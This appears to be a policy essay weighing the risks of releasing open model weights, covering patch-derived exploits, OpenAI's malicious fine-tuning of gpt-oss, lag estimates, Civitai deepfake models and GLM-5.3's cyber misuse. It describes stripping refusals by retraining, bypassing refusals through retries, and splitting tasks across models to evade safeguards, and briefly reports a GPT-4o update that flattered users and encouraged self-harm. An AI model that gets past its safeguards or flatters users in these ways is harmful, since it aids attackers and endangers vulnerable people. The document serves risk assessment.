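Giving defenders the best models first can also help attackers, because these programmes produce many fixes and each fix is a clue to the flaw it repairs. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade report *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to look for flaws since February, and has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla has also seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the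 flaws that stronger models found. A weaker model that could never have found a flaw itself may be able to exploit it once the fix shows where to look.

The number of usable clues could be very large. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). In Cyentia's data, Linux was among the software that organisations were slowest to fix.

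### What defenders are changing

Mozilla and Google have both moved their browsers to weekly updates. A rough calculation suggests that this greatly reduces users' exposure to exploits built from published fixes, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose fixes become public at random times, each ships in the next scheduled release, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. With monthly releases, the attacker has a working exploit before the fix ships 93% of the time, and can use it against every user for about 13 days, averaged over all fixes. With weekly releases, those figures fall to 71% and less than two days. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the exploit is ready before a weekly release ships the fix 93% of the time.

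Browser vendors can't ship fixes much faster without giving up the several days of testing that a release needs. So Mozilla is also trying to reveal less about the flaws it fixes. Antipov reports that it has gone back to withholding the tests that accompany security fixes until the fixes ship. It also keeps reports of fixed flaws private until most users have updated, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026).

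A third plan relies on attackers usually needing at least two flaws to take over Firefox, one to run code inside the part that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla intends to schedule its fixes so that the dangerous periods for the two kinds don't overlap. An attacker who learned of one flaw from a public fix would then have to find the other themselves. Epoch AI recommends the same approach, but its own experiment shows the limits, since GLM-5.3 did find the missing flaw. Mozilla has not said when the new schedule will start.

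Keeping fixes private until they ship also works less well than it used to. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Open-source projects often share flaws privately with the people preparing a fix, and a small leak may now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. KIberblick mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml who proposed a security fix in public, and somebody was scanning it ten minutes later. Secrecy ends when the fix ships, and Anthropic's Windows results suggest that a strong model can then work backwards from the patch even if the source code is hidden.

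None of this helps much with equipment that updates slowly. Epoch AI worries most about phones and the software in internet routers, where a fix can take weeks or months to arrive. Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and industrial control systems, which often can't be switched off for an update. They think reducing the number of flaws is a more lasting solution, for instance by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. That would protect new equipment long before it protected the equipment hospitals and factories already own.

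People can also handle only so many fixes. After a run of critical disclosures that some called "Black October", *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cited reports that incident responders were under strain. Lambert took this as a fairly hopeful sign that more people and money were going into repairs. But a company that took 900 days to fix half of its flaws will not obviously do better with several times as many.

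### What would count as a patch?

Disclosure helps defenders when a fix exists and users can install it quickly. Browsers nearly meet this condition, but a hospital scanner does not if its maker no longer repairs the flaw. A developer who argues for openness by analogy to software security needs to say what the fix would be and how it would reach the people at risk.

A developer can't patch released weights, because anyone can keep running the old version. For cyberattacks, defenders can instead try to fix the software that the model would attack. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview partly to give them time to do this. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 ended their head start about five months later (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

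How much a head start is worth depends on how long it lasts and how fast fixes spread. AISI estimates four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the head start seems to be getting shorter. At the speeds in Cyentia's data, organisations can fix about three quarters of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within six months, and nearly half of those in Mozilla's, but they took two and a half years to fix the first quarter of those in SAP's. Cyentia's times start when a flaw becomes public, whereas many of the flaws in Anthropic's project still had no fix.

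Biological knowledge has no obvious equivalent of a software patch. A vaccine might protect against one disease, but somebody would have to develop it, make enough of it and persuade people to take it, and a slightly different virus might need another. Better detection of outbreaks, or checks on who can buy the necessary materials, might also serve as a patch. But these defenses may have to be in place before the knowledge becomes public, because they can't be sent to the whole population as an automatic update.

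## Testing new model weights against weights already released

Nobody can patch or recall model weights after release, so a developer has to find out beforehand what misusers could do with them. It has to test retrained copies as well as the version it plans to publish, because they may answer requests that the published version would refuse. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

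### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who wants to misuse gpt-oss and has strong machine learning skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This person could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers simulated such a person by retraining gpt-oss themselves with OpenAI's own training software. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

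The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model still did well on general science questions.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, some from public datasets and some from OpenAI's own. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

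According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether a misuser could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the answer to the second question depends on what is already public.

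### The scores and the decision

To judge the absolute danger, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. In the model card, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too, but the model card's results are for a slightly later version of gpt-oss.

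To judge what the release would add, they compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
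| Errors in published protocols | Median of 42% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Significantly better than all three |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |

Retraining hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model finished 3 percentage points behind o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system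 would probably be noticed.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues report that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They also write that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability, which fits its lead on unpublished protocols.

The released models available for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had found that a retrained version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on average. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking only 11 days before gpt-oss. The comparison was correct on the day OpenAI released gpt-oss, but the same weights would have looked like a larger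 advance a month earlier.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine (METR, 2025). OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR was still dissatisfied that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can download gpt-oss and compare it with other open models, but without those thresholds they can't tell how close it came to High.

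### What the test left out

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models can do. This makes their conclusion more cautious, because giving the rivals the same training would probably have reduced gpt-oss's lead, unless gpt-oss is unusually easy to retrain. They list that as a factor they didn't measure.

The test didn't consider misusers with larger budgets, but this is probably a minor omission. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A misuser with much more money than the test assumed could therefore pay for the computing to train a new model, though they would still need the skill to do it.

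Time matters more, because the software that people connect to the weights will improve, even though the weights will never change. The test measured what OpenAI could get the model to do in mid-2025, with simple tools, fairly little specialist data and no examples of real zero-days. Wallace and colleagues expect that better ways of dividing work between AI agents, specialist hacking software or combinations with other models could raise the scores. A malicious user might, for instance, give a closed model the harmless-looking parts of a task and use gpt-oss for the parts the closed model would refuse.

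They also didn't try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues found a much stronger effect from filtering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the details of filtering may matter a great deal.

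Some improvements could come from people with no bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result, which misusers could then download without paying for the training. OpenAI's threat model doesn't cover this case.

Finally, the test concerns the chance of success, not how many people would try. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Qwen 3 Thinking has twice as many parameters, so it normally needs more hardware. A model that only matches Qwen's scores could still give more people the same ability. By early 2026, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues, but nobody knows how many would otherwise have used Qwen.

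### Inkling and ease of use

Thinking Machines considered ease of use more explicitly when it assessed its open-weight model Inkling, released on 15 July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the main question was whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. It describes a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier as "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability or ability to handle images and sound would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

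The company ran its own tests and hired four outside organisations to look for problems. To see what Inkling could do without safeguards, it also made versions of the model that no longer refused requests. It found that Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

It is hard to judge how much the extra considerations affected the decision. Thinking Machines describes its approach as a high-level framework and lists "what changes in capability or accessibility should pause progression" among the questions it has yet to answer. Without an answer to that question, another developer could consider the same factors and reach any conclusion.

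Hardware is one factor that outsiders can check. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 600 gigabytes of chip memory for a compressed version and 2 terabytes for the full one. Few individuals own such equipment, but others can rent it or use Inkling through a hosting company. Customising the model is also fairly easy, because customers can retrain it on Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines. The company can monitor what people do on Tinker, but not what they do with downloaded copies.

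Audio was Inkling's most unusual feature and the hardest to compare with existing models. The general benchmarks in the model card compare Inkling's text scores with those of five open-weight models, but its audio scores only with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model. The company did separately test harmful requests in sound and images. But a developer who adds an ability that open models mostly lack has few open models to compare it with, and may end up measuring only the abilities that are already common.

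If every developer considers only what its model adds to those already open, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. One of the open models on the card is GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released without reporting any results for cyber capability or safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold is unpublished, but it doesn't change when a rival releases a model. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, to guard against baseline drift.

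Thinking Machines also recommends releasing models in stages, starting with a monitored service and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. It did not publicly take Inkling through those stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the weights and the Tinker service were both available at launch. That may have been reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but it means Inkling's release does not test whether staged release works.

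### Measuring how far open models are behind

Developers often defend an open release by pointing to closed models that can already do the same things. The main evidence for how similar their capabilities are comes from estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers give an open model a set of tasks, find the closed model that first performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

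AISI gave models 70 short exercises in particular hacking skills, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated networks. On the exercises, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models from February. On the networks, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag covers both results. AISI trusts the longer figure less because it had fewer networks than exercises, and because a model may stop partway through an attack for lack of persistence rather than lack of hacking skill.

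*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses item response theory. This statistical method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, so CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests. Every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%.

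Epoch AI also combines many tests into an index. Its *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored as high on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured | Open model | Kind of task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, behind Opus 4.6 |
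| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | About 6 months, behind GPT-5.2 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | All subjects | 4 months on average |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tasks and partly because they cover different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind the frontier on AISI's short exercises but about eight months behind in CAISI's broader tests, as Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports. Test conditions also affect scores. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in a joint assessment with AISI two weeks later.

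The lag also depends on which dates researchers use. AISI measured it when an open model came out, which is when it is smallest. If an open model released in June matches a closed one released in February, the lag is four months, but if no better open model appears by September, it has grown to seven. An average over time therefore tends to be longer than a measurement at release. Researchers must also choose whether to count from a closed model's announcement or from the day the public could use it. For Anthropic's Mythos models, the choice changes the lag by about two months.

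Even a short lag between models can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Mythos Preview was about two months older than GLM-5.2, yet it scored 57% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026 with 32%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

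Kimi K3 also completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten, so an open model completed the attack less than four months after a closed one, but succeeded less often. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well, since one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI give no lag in months for Kimi K3, and warn that their estimate of its overall cyber ability is unusually uncertain because they calculated it from ExploitBench alone.

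### Equal scores, unequal availability

Even when an open and a closed model have the same score, one may be much easier to misuse. For the capability comparisons, CAISI switched off the leading closed models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the public can't get those versions. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean that misusers had the same ability four months earlier.

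Safeguards on open weights depend on the user's cooperation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that lacked an obvious bad purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A user who runs the weights privately can also train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

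A weaker model can be more useful to a misuser than its score suggests when attempts are cheap and private. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would buy one attempt with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek. If each DeepSeek attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. DeepSeek did considerably worse than Opus on the network, so its actual chance could be close to zero, and repeated attacks on a real company might set off alarms.

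Hardware, by contrast, limits misuse of the largest open models, since they need equipment that most people don't own. This obstacle doesn't last long. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Until smaller models catch up, many misusers would have to rely on a hosting company, which could monitor them and close their accounts.

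Developers can recall only closed models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, where OpenAI could stop distributing the weights but could not reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

### Does a closed equivalent justify an open release?

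A developer might argue that an open model gives misusers nothing new because they can already jailbreak a closed model of the same ability. The strength of this argument depends on how often the closed model's safeguards fail. Suppose 100 misusers would succeed with an unrestricted model. An open release could add up to 10 successes if the closed model's provider stops 10 of them, and up to 80 if the provider stops 80. In their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a misuser could get by jailbreaking o3. This version gives a sensible upper limit on o3's danger, but using it as the baseline for a release would assume that every safeguard fails and make the release look safer than it is.

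A mistaken release does more harm when it can't be reversed. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model will cause $50 million of harm a month. If it offers the model only through a service and withdraws it after two months, the expected harm is $10 million. If it publishes the weights and people use them for two years, the expected harm is $120 million. The open release would have to bring $110 million more in benefits than the service, or about $4.6 million a month over the two years. Some models might well meet that condition, so irreversibility doesn't rule out open release.

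If an equally capable open model already exists and is just as easy to use, being able to withdraw a new model would do little to prevent misuse, because misusers could switch to the open one. A closed equivalent doesn't have this effect, because its provider can withdraw it too. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026. If their weights had been public, people could have kept using them indefinitely.

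The best argument for releasing weights is that smaller defenders may need them. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may not qualify for a vetted programme, may be unable to send private data to an outside company, and may find that a closed model refuses legitimate security work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Cheap access to a good model would help the hospital find its problems, but someone would still have to fix them.

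Some of these defenders could manage without published weights. A service like Tinker lets customers retrain a model on their own data, while the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines believes such a service provides most of the benefits of openness with less risk than releasing the weights. The service would not suit defenders who must keep their data in-house or who fear that the provider will block them during an emergency.

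New weights add little for those defenders if an existing open model already meets their needs. If none does, the new weights probably also give misusers something they lacked, and the developer can no longer justify release by prior availability. New weights can still help defenders more than misusers, for example if the model is better at repairing flaws but no better at exploiting them. A developer who claims this would need to test both abilities, since overall cyber scores would not show the difference.

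## What misusers did after model weights were released

Researchers can learn how many people misuse a model, and how soon, only after its release. Image models have been public long enough for researchers to count the harmful versions people have made from them. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI used to attack Firefox, has been public only since late August 2026, and people still disagree about its effects.

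### Image models that imitate real people

People had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent. Many still used image models for this, so the existence of an earlier method did not predict low uptake of the new one.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a site where people share customised image models, for models tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, nearly all made to produce realistic images of a particular person. Users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022. In a closer study of about 2,000 models that imitated real people, 96% portrayed women, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent. Some of the targets were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

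Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer computer. People who downloaded a finished model didn't need to do any training. One user had uploaded 975 of the Civitai models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Tips across all the models totaled roughly $1,500, so few people can have made them for the money. When people gain so little from an activity, a small amount of work may deter them, so making it easier can matter a lot.

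Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm. One download could lead to thousands of images or to none, and not all of the images would be sexual. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had more explicit tags, but Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose. The count also leaves out privately shared models.

The release of Flux more directly tests the argument that publishing another open model adds little when similar ones are already public. Black Forest Labs published this open image model in August 2024, when the weights of Stable Diffusion had been public for about two years. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. In a sample of models with "Flux" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names, 29% of the Flux versions imitated real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion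 versions. People downloaded these Flux imitations from Civitai 721,705 times in about five months, nearly as many times as they downloaded the Stable Diffusion ones in more than two years.

The size of Flux's effect is uncertain because Hawkins and colleagues infer it mainly from the timing, and Civitai was growing and cheaper ways of retraining models were spreading in the same period. Their sample also accounts for only about a tenth of the downloads of "Celebrity" models, and it may miss many based on Stable Diffusion, because uploaders had less reason to name the model everyone was already using. Still, the jump suggests that a better open model can make a difference even when an older one is available.

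The sites that host models may also affect uptake. About 18% of the sampled models on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face, which prohibits content that depicts people without their consent. Civitai's rules mainly restricted the pictures that uploaders used to advertise a model. Some uploaders probably chose the more permissive site, so stricter rules on Civitai might have pushed them elsewhere. But a host can still make such models harder to find.

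### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. Given six hours, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

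Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

Z.ai justified the release by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed-model providers controlling them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai offered to audit open-source projects and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. This differs from the "already public" argument, because only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, and Z.ai presented that restriction as a reason to publish.

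The two-week delay may have provided little protection. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public, so stronger safeguards would protect only its own service and unaltered copies. The delay could do lasting good only if the partners used it to find and fix flaws. Two weeks is little time for that, since the organisations in the Cyentia Institute's data took longer to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products.

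Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai also released a cheaper version, GLM-5.3-Flash. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) estimated that it could run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. By 4 September, about a week after its release, another group had published a copy with the refusals removed. Hardware cost was therefore a weaker obstacle than the main model's size suggested, though the cheaper version may not hack as well.

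### How much better it was than earlier open models

Scores on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test, give the clearest comparison with what was already public.

| Model | Weights public? | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21% to 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% |
| Mythos Preview | No | 57% |
| Mythos 5 | No | 78.0% |

The scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.ai and the rest come from other testers, so small differences mean little. But GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 and 1.7 times as high as Kimi K3. To claim that GLM-5.3 added little, a developer in Z.ai's position would have had to compare it with closed models.

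Government tests support this. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that on 17 September the US agency CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits.

The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model.

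Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that chance could easily produce. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never past those of the safeguarded Claude models.

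Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people think open ones are dangerous. Z.ai also gains when its model looks as capable as Mythos, so its interests don't offset Anthropic's bias. The results from CAISI, Japan's institute and Irregular are therefore more useful than the agreement between the two companies. Anthropic's comparison of safeguards has less outside support, and it matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a service or leave their copy unaltered.

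### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

In April, Nathan Lambert wrote that an open model as capable as Mythos was a "more nuanced" case than earlier scares about open weights, because the weaknesses of computer systems were real and well known. By 6 October he was more confident, arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level of ability and that its weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become open in April. He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

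On 30 October, after the "Black October" disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He admitted that he should have defined "fine", and doubted that the word suited an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

Lambert's critics had objected that safety researchers never predicted a true disaster, and he replied with examples. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was more reasonable, and observed that the chaos had so far affected only companies running large digital products.

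The calm after GLM-5.3's release in September is weak evidence about what would have followed an open release of Mythos in April, because Anthropic's partners spent the months in between looking for software flaws. If they and the software makers fixed many of the worst ones, software was safer by September than it had been in April. How much safer is unclear, since maintainers had been slow to patch the open-source flaws that Anthropic disclosed.

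Lambert also judged the release after less than six weeks. Attackers need time to build a new model into their tools, and victims often discover or report attacks months later. He also predicted a clear increase in incidents, which means he expected positive marginal risk. He can cite that prediction in reply to people who expected society to break down, but a developer deciding whether to publish would still have to weigh the extra incidents against the benefits.

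### What the UK's cyber agency saw

On 3 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was helping people discover many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were using software, originally built for authorised security testing, that has AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. They combined it with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The agency named six such tools but did not name GLM-5.3.

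These two statements are compatible because the first was about whether exploitation kept pace with newly discovered flaws, and the second was about attacks in which AI helped. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Attackers can therefore use AI more often without exploiting more of the new flaws.

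The agency also said that the tools gave attackers "no new capability" but did provide "an uplift in capability". It probably meant that a typical attacker could already perform each step, but that agents work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. This resembles the hypothetical attack tool whose installer led more people to try it. If cheap models have made these attacks more common, attackers' existing capability is a poor justification for releasing the models.

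A rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall, because some criminals may have added AI to attacks they would have made anyway. Those attacks would do extra harm only if AI made them more successful or more damaging.

### How much of the rise came from GLM-5.3?

The timing fits, since Z.ai published the weights in late August and the NCSC dates the rise from September. But attackers were using AI agents before then. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at Dream reported that open-source agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

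Other open models were available. GLM-5.2 had been public since June, and before GLM-5.3 came out, CAISI had found Kimi K3 more capable than GLM-5.2. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had predicted that GLM-5.2 alone would cause a surge in AI-driven attacks within the year. He argued that hackers had been wary of closed models because providers kept records that could later expose their methods and targets, whereas an open model let them work in private. He expected criminals to start selling access to privately hosted copies. That would take them some time, so a rise in September could be a slow response to GLM-5.2 or a fast one to GLM-5.3.

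The kind of attack makes the older models a more likely explanation. GLM-5.3's clearest advance was in building exploits, but the NCSC described attackers finding familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. An attacker may not need the best open model to find these. A criminal might still prefer GLM-5.3 because it is more reliable or because the Flash version is cheap.

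Illegal resale of access to closed models accounts for another part of the rise, but the NCSC did not say how much. Keeping GLM-5.3's weights private would not have stopped attackers who buy this access. Providers can find and close the resold accounts, but evidently not quickly enough to prevent a market.

Because attackers have these alternatives, a model's release may cause only a small part of a rise in attacks. Suppose AI-assisted attacks rose from 100 a month to 200, and that 40 of the extra attacks used resold access, 30 used older open models, and 30 used GLM-5.3. If 20 of the GLM-5.3 attacks would otherwise have been carried out with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, the release added only 10 attacks a month, though it could still have made the other 20 more damaging.

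Better detection may also explain some of the rise. The NCSC said the tools were noisy and easy to detect. As security teams learned to recognise the tools, they may have started labelling as AI-assisted some attacks that they would have missed or attributed to people in the summer. The records on published exploit code have the same problem.

Any benefit to defenders has to be subtracted from the harm. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in when closed models refused to help, and small teams may be using GLM-5.3 in similar ways. Attacks they prevent will not appear in incident statistics, and each flaw they find and report adds to the number of disclosures, which may make things look worse. Defenders using AI, including closed models, probably produced some of the "Black October" disclosures.

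The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" in the long run, because they control the systems and can change them. But David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Z.ai's case for openness depends heavily on how long AI helps attackers more than defenders.

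Cheap open models as a group have probably contributed to the rise, since the NCSC names them as one of its causes. Nobody has published a count of attacks by model, so the public evidence doesn't show how much of the rise is due to GLM-5.3 or whether its release did any harm.

### The data that would settle it

The most useful data would be a record of which model was used in each attack. Investigators who seize an attacker's server, or recover an agent's instructions from a victim's network, could note the model and whether the attacker ran it privately. National agencies could then publish weekly totals without naming victims. Closed-model providers could report how many resold accounts they closed and what the buyers were doing, and companies that host open models could do the same for GLM-5.3.

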